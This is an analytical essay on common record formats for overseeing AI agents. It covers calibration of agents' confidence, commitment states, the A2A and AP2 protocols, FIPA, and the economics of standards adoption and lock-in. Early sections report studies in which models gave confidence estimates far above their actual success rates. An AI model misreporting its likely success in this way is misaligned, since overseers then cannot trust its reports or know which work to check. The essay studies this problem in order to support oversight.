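| Software changes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Software changes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Software changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Open conjectures | A frontier model | 62% | 10% | *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* |
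| Financial documents | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 81% | Sánchez |
| Financial documents | Fable 5 | 94% | 89% | Sánchez |

The models in the last two rows resemble the timber and fittings agents, but differ less from each other. An overseer who accepted everything above 90 would get about 11 errors per 100 answers from one model and 19 from the other. The exact numbers are uncertain because Sánchez's grading program sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form.

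Overconfidence seems to depend heavily on task difficulty. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on two sets of command-line tasks. On the harder set, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. A supplier could therefore find that its agent is well calibrated on routine purchases even though it is overconfident on the unusual ones an overseer most wants to catch.

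A model's estimate also depends on when it is asked and how the question is worded. In the software experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, but was 61% for the finished change. Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs when it reviewed a change cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. Two suppliers using the same model could therefore report very different numbers because they asked at different times or in different words.

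Early estimates are the most useful to an overseer, who wants to step in before the agent spends money, but they can be the least informative. Li and colleagues found that halfway through the research tasks, average confidence was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. The best measure at that point ranked successful runs above failed ones only about 60% of the time. The agents often dropped one line of search and started another, so their early estimates applied to plans they later abandoned. Early estimates were more informative on command-line tasks, where an agent's actions change the system and are harder to abandon. Purchases may be more like command-line tasks, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

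Poorly calibrated numbers can still help with sorting. In the conjecture study, a solved problem had a higher score than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' confidence scores in general work for ranking, but not as probabilities unless recalibrated. The furniture maker's overseer could use the timber agent's scores to decide which of that agent's orders to read first. Merging all three agents' actions into one list sorted by score would be a mistake, because the most overconfident agent's actions would end up at the bottom.

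Recalibration can work well if someone records the outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Hathidara trained a small model on the outcomes of its own attempts at simulated household tasks, and its error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. A common format would make such corrections easier only if it included a field for the outcome and a definition of "right".

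### How measurement science agreed

Physical measurement had a similar problem. Two laboratories might both report a length as 100 mm ± 0.1 mm, but one could mean that the true length has about a 68% chance of being within that range, and the other a 95% chance. The second laboratory's measurement would then be about twice as precise.

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the CIPM, asked the international bureau that it supervises to deal with this. The bureau convened a working group, which agreed on a short recommendation in 1980, and the CIPM issued its own in 1981. Experts nominated by four international organisations then expanded the CIPM's recommendation into the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. The 100-page guide was published in 1993 in the name of seven international organisations, according to *Uncertainty of Measurement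 Results* from NIST, the US standards agency. The process took 16 years, but the principles were agreed in the first four. NIST adopted a policy based on them in October 1992, before the guide came out.

The GUM lets people estimate uncertainty from statistical analysis of repeated measurements or from other information, such as a manufacturer's specification or experience. It expresses both kinds of estimate as standard deviations so that people can combine them. Suppliers of AI agents could do something similar by allowing several methods, naming the one used and expressing every result as the probability of a stated event.

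The comparison has limits. Laboratories can compare their measurements of the same reference object, such as a steel bar, which changes little from year to year. A supplier may replace an agent's model every few months, and the old calibration results may no longer apply. The GUM also had an unusually strong sponsor in the CIPM. According to ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), the CIPM's recommendation is the only one on expressing measurement uncertainty that an intergovernmental organisation has adopted. No body with comparable authority has asked for a common way to report agents' confidence. Judging by the GUM's history, a short agreement on what information must accompany each number could take a few years, and detailed rules could take much longer.

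### What a commitment is

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs negotiate or work together, has a compact notation for commitments. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) gives it as:

`C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)`

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent, or outcome, if the antecedent, or condition, holds. The timber purchase involves at least three commitments:

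```
Delivery: C(merchant, furniture maker, €40,000 paid, oak boards delivered)
Purchase: C(furniture maker, merchant, order accepted, €40,000 paid)
Transfer: C(invoice agent, furniture maker, noon on Wednesday, €40,000 sent)
```

The parties to the first two commitments are companies, because the timber agent was only acting for the furniture maker. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that today's protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. The third commitment is an internal instruction, which the merchant may know nothing about.

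*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines nine states that a commitment can pass through in today's agent systems. A commitment is "agreed" once the other side accepts a request, "detached" once its condition holds, and "executing" once the work starts. It can end as "discharged", "violated", "cancelled" or "released". In the usual terminology, a debtor cancels its own commitment, while a creditor releases the debtor from it.

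Suppose the overseer cancels the timber order at 9:00 on Wednesday but forgets the payment:

| Time | Event | Delivery | Purchase | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16:00 | The merchant accepts the order | Agreed | Detached | Does not exist |
| Overnight | The invoice agent schedules the payment | Agreed | Detached | Agreed |
| Wednesday 9:00 | The overseer cancels the order | Released | Cancelled | Agreed |
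| Wednesday 12:00 | The payment time arrives | Released | Cancelled | Executing |

The company no longer owes the merchant anything, but €40,000 leaves its account at noon because nobody cancelled the third commitment. A better condition would have been "noon on Wednesday, and the order is still in force". The overseer's screen should at least show that the transfer depends on the purchase.

The rule for moving between states is:

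`next state = δ(current state, event; accepted terms)`

The merchant's 24-hour cancellation window belongs in the accepted terms. A cancellation request at 9:00 on Wednesday moves the purchase to "cancelled", but the same request at 17:00 does not, because the window has closed. An overseer who sees only the current state cannot tell whether a request will succeed.

The definition also separates a report of completion from completion itself. The merchant's report that it has delivered the boards is only evidence. The commitment becomes "discharged" when the furniture maker has checked that evidence against the agreed outcome. This would remove the ambiguity in the word "completed", but somebody would have to do the check.

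The terms must stay fixed as well. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives the example of a commitment to supply a fig, which a seller cannot discharge by supplying jam. If the merchant offers pine because it has run out of oak, the record needs a new commitment, not an edit to the old one. But the parties can change. *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (2014) says that a commitment can be delegated or assigned. The merchant could delegate delivery to a haulage company or assign its right to payment to a bank. An overseer trying to stop the transaction would then have to contact someone else.

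### What A2A and AP2 record

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give work to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the protocol treats the second agent as opaque, so the first has access to the task and the states it passes through, but not to the second agent's model, memory or plan.

There are also nine of these states, but they differ from the previous nine. "Submitted" and "working" are active. "Input required" and "authorisation required" mean the agent is waiting. "Completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected" are final, and the ninth is for unknown states. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of a task, which include an identifier, the status, the results and the message history. The list has no field for a debtor, a creditor, a deadline, a cancellation window or confidence.

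The most serious difficulty for an overseer is that an A2A task can end just as a commitment begins. If the timber agent's task is to place an order, the task is "completed" at 16:00 on Tuesday. The merchant will accept a cancellation for another 24 hours, but a request to cancel the completed task produces an error. An overseer who listed the tasks in the "working" state would not see the order. Another supplier might instead keep the task in "working" until the timber arrived.

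A2A allows a task to contain any extra data in a metadata field. An agent can also declare a named extension and require the other side to support it. Suppliers could use these features to define a commitment record without waiting for a new version of the protocol. But if each supplier defined its own, the overseer would again have to handle three formats.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closer to recording a commitment, because it has to give merchants and banks proof that an agent may spend someone's money. The proof is a signed document called a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. If no human will be present for the purchase, it works roughly like this:

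1. The purchasing manager signs "open" mandates, which set limits such as the type of goods and the maximum price.
2. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs the exact contents of the checkout.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout, which contain its hash.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the limits.
5. They return signed receipts that accept or reject them.

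In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party agreed to. They could also prevent the duplicate order described earlier, in which the merchant's reply got lost and the timber agent tried again. Under AP2, an agent must not present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one, so a timeout alone would not justify a second attempt.

A mandate is still mainly a permission. Its expiry time limits how long the agent may use it, and AP2 recommends keeping that period as short as the task allows. The deadline for cancelling the order is separate. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to other formats, so the merchant could include its cancellation terms there, but AP2 doesn't require this.

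| Part of a commitment | A2A task | AP2 mandates and receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor and creditor | No fields in the task | Buyer's authority and merchant's signature |
| Condition | No | Limits on the purchase, checked beforehand |
| Outcome | In the messages, as free text or data | Exact checkout, identified by its hash |
| State | Nine task states | Accepted or rejected |
| Last moment to cancel | No | Only if the checkout includes it |

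These formats are also still changing. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes AP2 at its launch, when an Intent Mandate recorded the buyer's request and a Cart Mandate covered the final purchase. Version 0.2 defines neither, so software written for them would need changes.

### FIPA and the problem of checking beliefs

FIPA, the body founded in 1996 that published the FIPA-ACL message format, tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages as well as their layout. It defined each type of message by what the sender believed and intended. An agent could properly send an "inform" message saying that oak was in stock only if it believed this and intended the receiver to believe it too.

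The researchers Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge pointed out in 1998 that outsiders could not test this. A merchant's agent that lies about its stock can send the same message as one that tells the truth. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) summarises the objection that verifying an agent's intentions requires knowing its inner workings, which is impossible in many circumstances. A standard with such definitions therefore cannot have a full conformance test for agents from competing companies.

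One reply was to define messages by their public effects. A promise to deliver oak creates a commitment, whatever the agent privately intends. Anyone who can read the messages can record the commitment and later check whether the oak arrived. *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024) gives this as the reason commitments suit an objective, verifiable definition. Researchers redefined FIPA's most common messages in these terms. In 1999, Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani suggested instead defining a message by the replies that the conversation allowed after it. FIPA's original definitions still had some use for designers, who can inspect their own agents.

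FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE, an engineering association, in 2005. Its message format survived in research software, but commercial agents did not adopt it as a common language. The dispute over verification was probably not the main reason, because the commitment-based versions answered the objection and did not spread commercially either. Fleming and colleagues place more emphasis on FIPA's cumbersome vocabularies.

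The objection also applies to uncertainty annotations, because "I am 90% sure" reports an internal state. Suppliers may have commercial reasons not to reveal more about those states. However, anyone with the outcomes of a thousand such reports can check their calibration, meaning whether about 90% were right, even though no single report can be verified from outside. A standard that left out the outcomes would repeat FIPA's mistake of relying on internal states that outsiders can't verify.

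### The minimum fields

An uncertainty annotation needs six fields. The values here are invented for the timber order:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No approved merchant offered the same boards for less on 1 December |
| Probability | 0.9 |
| Method | Stated confidence, with the model's version and the wording of the question |
| Time of the estimate | 1 December, 15:58, before the order |
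| Who decides whether the claim was right, and when | Purchasing department, by 4 December |
| Track record | 170 right out of 200 earlier orders with similar scores |

The track record is the hardest to supply. With 170 right out of 200, the agent's true success rate is probably between 79% and 89%, so its 0.9 is slightly too high. With 17 right out of 20, the range would be 64% to 95%, which is too wide for the overseer to conclude much. A furniture maker that buys timber twice a month would need more than eight years to collect 200 orders from one agent, and the agent's supplier would replace the model long before then. The supplier could combine results from many customers, but only if they all judged "right" in the same way. This is the strongest practical reason to agree on the meaning of the claim as well as the name of the field.

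A pending commitment needs nine fields. This is the furniture maker's commitment to pay the merchant, as it stood early on Wednesday, before the overseer cancelled the order:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and fixed terms | Order 2281, oak boards, €40,000 |
| Debtor, and the agent that acted for it | Furniture maker, timber agent |
| Creditor | Example Timber |
| Condition | The merchant accepts the order |
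| Outcome | The merchant receives €40,000 |
| State, with the evidence for it | Detached, merchant's confirmation of 1 December, 16:00 |
| Due date | 15 December |
| Last moment to reverse it, how, and at what cost | 2 December, 16:00, through the merchant's website, free |
| Linked commitments | Transfer scheduled by the invoice agent for 2 December, 12:00 |

Most of this information already exists when an agent places an order, but different parties hold it. The merchant has the cancellation terms, the timber agent has the order details, and only the invoice agent has a record of the transfer. The last field also requires the invoice agent to record the timber agent's order number when it schedules the transfer, even though the two agents come from different suppliers.

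## Telling a coordination problem from a lack of private benefit

The overseer could have stopped the €40,000 payment more easily if the invoice agent had recorded the timber agent's order number. The two agents come from different suppliers, who might never agree on a field for it, for one of two reasons. Each might be willing to add the field but see no point until the other does, which is a coordination problem. Or there might be a lack of private benefit, where the field would cost each supplier more than it brings in, even if everyone used it, because most of the benefit goes to the overseer. Either way, an outsider sees a format that nobody uses. But talks can solve a coordination problem, while a lack of private benefit needs payment, liability or a rule.

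### Six suppliers and one format

Suppose six suppliers of AI agents are deciding whether to adopt a common record format. Adopting costs a supplier 8 units of money and earns it 2 for each other supplier that adopts. This gain is a network effect, because as more suppliers use the format, more monitoring tools can read it and customers can combine agents more easily.

| Other suppliers that adopt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
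|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for a supplier that adopts | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A supplier that stays out gets 0. If no other supplier adopts, it would lose 8 by adopting alone, so it is better off staying out. If the other five adopt, it gains 2 by joining them. Universal adoption and no adoption are both stable, because in either case no supplier can do better by changing only its own decision. All six would prefer universal adoption but can get stuck with none, which is called excess inertia.

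It doesn't take much doubt to keep them there. Say a supplier thinks that each of the others will adopt with probability q. Its expected result is:

`2 × 5q − 8 = 10q − 8`

This is positive only if q is above 0.8. A supplier that thinks each of the others is 70% likely to adopt expects to lose 1, so it stays out. If all six reason this way, none of them adopts, even though each expected most of the others to adopt.

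The suppliers could solve this coordination problem by signing an agreement that takes effect only if all six sign, so that none risks being the only adopter. A large customer could also promise to cover any adopter's losses. If all six then adopted, there would be no losses and the customer would pay nothing.

### When the benefit goes to other people

Now suppose that each other adopter brings a supplier only 1. Overseers and third parties, such as merchants who would otherwise receive mistaken orders, gain 4 from each supplier that adopts. If all six adopt:

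- each supplier gets 5 × 1 − 8 = −3, so together they lose 18
- overseers and third parties gain 6 × 4 = 24
- society as a whole is 6 better off

No supplier will adopt, whatever it expects the others to do. The agreement that worked before would not help here because every supplier that signed it would lose 3.

The people who benefit could pay each supplier slightly more than 3 and still keep almost 6 of their 24. But a supplier that took the payment and adopted alone would lose almost 5, so this payment only converts the lack of private benefit into a coordination problem. A better scheme would offer slightly more than 8 to a lone adopter and reduce everyone's payment by 1 for each further adopter. Each supplier would then gain by adopting, however many others had adopted, and the payments would total only a little over 18 once all six had adopted.

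Similarly, a fine of slightly more than 3 for staying out would make universal adoption stable, but a supplier that expected to be the only adopter would adopt only if the fine were above 8.

Partial success can be worse than failure. If k suppliers adopt, the total effect on society is:

`k(k − 1) − 8k + 4k = k(k − 5)`

Society loses 6 if three suppliers adopt, breaks even if five do, and gains only if all six do. Under these numbers, a voluntary scheme that recruited half the suppliers would therefore do harm. If overseers gained 9 from each adopter, however, even one adopter would be worthwhile.

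One can tell the two problems apart by asking whether a supplier would adopt the format if all the others already had. It would in the coordination problem, because it would gain 2, but not when there is a lack of private benefit, because it would lose 3.

### How companies can turn down a worthwhile standard

Real suppliers may gain something from a standard, but less than it costs them. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) work out when this happens. They distinguish direct network effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as with a computer that attracts more software when more people own it. A log format has an indirect effect if its popularity leads software companies to build more monitoring tools for it.

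In their model, a buyer is willing to pay `r + v(y)` for a product. Here r is what the product is worth to that buyer by itself, y is the number of people the buyer expects to use compatible products, and v(y) is the value of having them as fellow users. Companies can charge:

`price = A + v(y) − z`

A is the highest value of r among buyers, and z is the total number of units sold. y is the number of people using one company's product if the products are incompatible, or any company's product if they are compatible. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling, because buyers who expect a company to dominate will pay more for its product, which helps it to dominate.

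Take two equal companies with no production costs, and let A be 10 and v(y) be y/2 over the relevant range. Each company chooses how much to sell, taking its rival's sales and the buyers' expectations as given. The model then produces these results:

| | Incompatible | Compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold by each company | 4 | 5 |
| Price | 4 | 5 |
| Profit of the two companies together | 32 | 50 |
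| Buyers' gain after paying the price | 32 | 50 |

Compatibility raises the companies' combined profits by 18 and the buyers' gain by 18. If agreeing on a standard and redesigning the products costs 25 in total, the companies will refuse, although society would be 11 better off. Payments between the two companies would not help, because their combined profits would rise by less than the total cost, and the rest of the benefit would go to the buyers.

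Companies of unequal size have a further difficulty. A standard needs everyone's consent, and the larger company may lose customers to the smaller one once their products work together. Katz and Shapiro find that companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would benefit society. Licence fees or shared costs can help here, since the smaller company can compensate the larger one. (Which of today's suppliers are in that position is a separate question.)

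These results assume that compatibility has a one-off cost. If it instead adds enough to the cost of each unit, companies may sell less, charge more and favour a standard that leaves buyers worse off. This matters for action logs because every logged action takes up storage.

A company that owns a format has a reason to promote it, for example by giving away software, if it expects to recover the cost later. Its format can therefore beat a better one that nobody has a reason to promote.

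### Waiting too long and moving too soon

If the six suppliers decide one at a time, in public, the coordination problem can disappear. Once five have adopted, the sixth gains 2 by joining. The fifth can foresee this, so it joins too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier supplier, back to the first. This works only if the suppliers know each other's costs. If one of them might face a cost of 11, the others can't be sure that it will join, because it would lose money even if all the others joined.

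The chain also leaves out time. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied markets that have an installed base, meaning existing users of an older technology, and where users can move to a new one only gradually. The first to move suffer most from the temporary incompatibility. If a supplier changed its log format in January, its customers' existing dashboards might be unable to read its logs until the other suppliers changed in June. Each supplier would rather wait until June, so they may all keep their old formats.

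Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite failure, excess momentum, in which users rush to a new standard and strand those who stay behind. Suppose all six suppliers share an old format, which gives each a benefit of 2 for every other user, or 10 in total. If five leave for a new format, the sixth loses all 10. It will probably follow them even if the old format suited it better, and the five have no reason to consider its loss when deciding whether to switch.

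Excess momentum is a danger for agent records because many of the candidate formats are unfinished. If suppliers added a "confidence" field before agreeing what it referred to, there would soon be an installed base of dashboards showing values like 0.9 with no agreed meaning. Correcting the definition later would be a second coordination problem.

Companies can exploit these effects. According to Farrell and Saloner, a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently, and announcing a product early can decide whether a new technology succeeds. A supplier that announced its own record format for next year might persuade customers to wait instead of adopting an existing one. This would not necessarily be bad, since the later format could be better.

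### Lock-in by early chance

Early adopters can also determine the outcome by accident. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone else chooses it too. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the fact that it won isn't evidence that it was better.

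Arthur's model has two kinds of buyer, in equal numbers, who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Suppose software companies value log format A at 10 and format B at 4, while banks value A at 4 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 2 to a format's value. At first, software companies choose A and banks choose B. But if B gets four more adopters than A, the next software company values B at 4 + 8 = 12 and A at 10, before adding the equal amount that both formats gain from their other adopters, so it and every later buyer choose B.

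The lead changes like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, so one format gets four ahead after an average of 16 choices. If B is four ahead, a small subsidy could still rescue A, because a software company would choose A for slightly more than 2. Once B is ten adopters ahead, the company needs more than 14. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in. He adds that buyers who try to predict what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse.

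Some of Arthur's assumptions fit software poorly. In his 1983 model, nobody owns either technology, buyers cannot wait, and each buyer keeps its choice permanently. A supplier of AI agents can change its log format in an update, so switching costs are more likely to come from what its customers have built around the format, such as dashboards, alert rules and years of stored records.

### The dispute over QWERTY

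The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes's 1867 typewriter. The metal arms that printed the letters jammed if a typist hit keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters without such arms, and some used a layout called "Ideal", whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

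David argues that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, made QWERTY the standard. The first touch typists learned on QWERTY machines. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the machines that most typists could use. Retraining a typist was expensive, but changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the alternative machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. David thinks the industry settled too early on "the wrong system".

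His evidence that it was wrong includes US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, would pay for itself within ten days of their return to work.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) is their shorter magazine account. The Navy's report compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak with 18 who had more training on QWERTY, but it calculated the two groups' progress differently, which cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was a Navy officer at the time and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

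Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of Dvorak training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar ability, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on QWERTY lessons.

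Another study described in Reason shows how much the size of the advantage matters. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. That saves about 2.5% of typing time, so a typist would need roughly 4,100 hours, or about two years of full-time typing, to recover the 104 hours. It could take even longer, because the study had no comparison group that practised on QWERTY for the same time, and some of the gain may have come from practice alone.

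Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence about the keyboard. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also doubts David's account, concluding that the layouts in the QWERTY family were efficient adaptations to their own users' needs. These findings do not refute the models of Arthur or of Farrell and Saloner, and David presented his story as an illustration that could not show how common such cases are. Network effects clearly matter for other technologies. For example, a track gauge becomes more valuable to one railway as more connecting railways use it, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains.

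The dispute does set a standard of proof for anyone who claims that suppliers of AI agents are stuck with bad formats. They have to show that another format has better fields and that the improvement is worth more than the cost of switching. Otherwise, keeping the current format is a reasonable decision.

### How MCP spread

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024, with ready-made connections to services such as GitHub, Slack and Google Drive. OpenAI, one of its main competitors, announced support in March 2025, and Google followed in April. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. By then, according to Anthropic, there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and the main software libraries were being downloaded 97 million times a month.

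Download counts overstate use because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. The decisions by OpenAI and Google are better evidence, because within five months two large competitors had accepted a format they did not control.

MCP had an easier start than the six suppliers. A developer who adopted it on the first day could connect an AI application to GitHub without waiting for any other developer. In terms of the game, suppose the effort of adopting counts as 1 and the ready-made connections are worth 3. A lone adopter would gain 2, so developers would not get stuck in an outcome where nobody adopts. There was also a network effect, because each new server made the protocol more useful to every application that supported it.

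MCP standardises the name and arguments of a tool call because the tool cannot work without them. It leaves the content of log messages free-form, and a tool can work without a common description of what it did. MCP's success is therefore good evidence that suppliers will quickly adopt fields they need for their own products, but weak evidence that they will do the same for fields that mainly help an overseer.

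### Which problem each record has

As with MCP, suppliers have their own reasons to adopt the basic fields of an action log. Their engineers need the time, the tool, the error and the previous step to find faults, and customers want to see these fields in the monitoring software they already have. Anthropic's decision in October to send agent traces to customers' existing tools is consistent with this. Agreeing on common names for the fields is mostly a coordination problem, and a fairly mild one, because even a lone adopter gets some benefit.

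The fields that record each action's principal, authority and full arguments help the overseer work out who allowed a €40,000 order, but they require the supplier to store sensitive data and may create evidence for a customer's claim against it. A supplier might well leave these fields out even if all its competitors included them. The likely exception is a supplier whose large customers refuse to buy without them.

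Uncertainty annotations come closest to lacking a private benefit for suppliers. In the software experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the models predicted that they would succeed on most tasks, but they failed on most. With accurate estimates, customers would have known to check most of the work. Common definitions would also let buyers compare suppliers, which helps the supplier with the best results and hurts the one with the worst. So, unlike in a coordination problem, each new adopter does not raise the benefit for all the others.

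Still, a trustworthy confidence figure would let the furniture maker review fewer orders by hand, and it might pay extra for that. But a supplier could earn this money with a figure in its own format, so it has a reason to measure uncertainty well and little reason to measure it the same way as its competitors.

Pending commitments most closely resemble the original six-supplier game, at least in the fields that link one agent's work to another's. The invoice agent can check whether the timber order is still in force only if both agents use the same order number. If both suppliers add a field for that number, both gain because their shared customer doesn't have to recover a mistaken payment, but neither gains by adding it alone.

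The deadline for cancelling is harder to standardise, because a merchant that makes it prominent may lose sales and a supplier that records the wrong deadline may get the blame. But merchants and banks also lose money in disputed purchases, so they have some reason to insist on good records of payments. No similar group has a reason to insist on a record of an agent's promise to send a report by Friday, so commitments that involve money will probably get a common format first.

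These judgements are based on what the records contain and who would use them, and figures on suppliers' costs could change them. A useful sign is whether a supplier already produces the information for its own purposes. If six suppliers keep detailed records, each in its own format, agreeing on a common one may be enough. An agreed format would probably go unused if they don't keep the records at all.

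### Ninety-six adapters or twenty

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to make products work together. Users can converge on one technology by themselves, companies can negotiate in a standards body, or everyone can follow a leader. The fourth way is to leave the products as they are and either connect them with converters (adapters, in the case of agent records) or use several technologies side by side.

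Suppose there are 12 agent products and 8 monitoring tools. If every tool reads every product's records directly, someone must write 12 × 8 = 96 adapters. With a common format, each product needs one program to write it and each tool needs one to read it, for a total of 12 + 8 = 20. If each product changes its own format twice a year, the direct approach also requires 192 adapter updates a year, compared with 24 for the common format.

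The furniture maker, by contrast, has three agents and one monitoring tool, so it needs three direct adapters, or four programs if it uses a common format. The format saves work only across the whole market, so a single customer this size has little reason to push for a standard.

The great advantage of an adapter is that a company can build it without its competitors' consent. In the 1960s, as Katz and Shapiro recount, the computer maker Honeywell wrote a program that let its machines run software written for IBM's. But a company may still have too little incentive to build an adapter that would benefit society. In the earlier example with two equal companies, compatibility raises each company's profit by 9 and benefits society by 36. If an adapter costs 20, neither company will build it alone, because its rival and the buyers would get most of the benefit.

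A small company, by contrast, may build an adapter even when the cost exceeds the benefit to society, because the adapter can win it so many customers from a large company. Part of its profit is just money that the large company used to earn.

Adapters can also delay a standard. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, find that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that the availability of converters can make matters worse. This could happen with the six suppliers if adapters let each of them gain 1 without adopting the common format. Universal adoption would still bring each supplier 2, but a supplier that adopts now gives up a guaranteed gain of 1. It would therefore need to think each of the others is more than 90% likely to join, up from 80% without adapters.

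Farrell and Saloner also find that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. With agent records, a supplier could do this by renaming fields often or limiting how much data customers can export. It could also log only a hash of each order, perhaps for good privacy reasons.

### What changes if AI writes the adapters

AI models can write much of this software, which weakens one of the main arguments for a standard. Say an adapter takes a programmer ten days. The direct approach then takes 960 days and the common format 200, so the standard saves 760 days. If AI writes the adapters and a person spends one hour reviewing each, the direct approach takes 96 hours and the common format 20. The standard still saves almost 80% of the work, but only 76 hours across the whole market.

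Errors are a bigger concern than labour. If each program has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake in meaning, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 62% with 96 adapters and 18% with 20 programs. A typical mistake would be to treat MCP's "completed" as proof that an order exists. The software would run normally and show the overseer a green tick, so the error might go unnoticed until the timber failed to arrive.

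A model can avoid some of these mistakes by reading both specifications, and it could check a translation against the merchant's order book if it had access. It has much less information to use when the specifications don't define a field. In the experiment by Fleming and colleagues, asking about unclear general-knowledge questions helped far less without a list of the possible readings. A common standard would provide that list for each field, and test cases to check whether an adapter had chosen correctly. AI-written adapters therefore reduce the need for common field names more than the need for common definitions, and they can't supply facts that an agent never recorded.

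AI could also help a standard spread, because it makes adoption cheaper too. Suppose the cost of adopting falls from 8 to 4 in the version of the game where each other adopter brings a supplier only 1. If all six suppliers adopt, each now gains 1 instead of losing 3. The lack of private benefit has become a coordination problem, which an agreement among the suppliers could solve. But AI lowers only the programming part of the cost, so if most of the 8 comes from storing sensitive data or from giving customers evidence to use in a dispute, the cost will not fall to 4.

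## Working out which companies gain and which pay

The six suppliers in the earlier game all had the same costs and benefits. Real suppliers differ in size and in what they sell, so a record format that helps one company can hurt another.

### Fighting over a format or sharing one

Companies with incompatible products each try to make their own technology the standard, while companies with compatible products compete on price and quality within one standard. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) points out that one kind of competition may use up more of an industry's profits than the other. Sometimes all the companies prefer the same kind, but when they disagree, either side may get its way.

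Take two suppliers of agents, A and B, each with its own record format. If they fight, the winner earns €100 million and the loser nothing, and both spend money on price cuts and free software along the way. If they share a format, customers can easily compare the agents and switch between them, so each supplier earns only €30 million. In millions of euros:

| Situation | A's chance of winning | Each supplier's spending on the fight | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Each gets from sharing | What they want |
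|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, expensive fight | 50% | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Both want to share |
| Equal rivals, cheap fight | 50% | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 | Both want to fight |
| A far ahead | 90% | 10 | 80 | 0 | 30 | Only B wants to share |

Equal rivals that want to avoid an expensive fight may still argue over whose format to use. If B spends 5 converting its products to A's format, it ends up with 25. That is better than the 20 it would get from a fight, but B would rather A did the converting. If A is far ahead, they can't make a deal, because sharing would cost A 50 and bring B only 30, which is too little to compensate A.

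Few customers choose an agent for its log format, so companies would gain little from fighting over log formats alone. They have more at stake in records that affect how easily a customer can leave.

### Open layers and closed ones

Two products, such as printers and ink, are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. A company gains when the complements of its main product are cheap and plentiful, so it has a reason to support open standards for them. It also has a reason to keep control of whatever makes customers stay.

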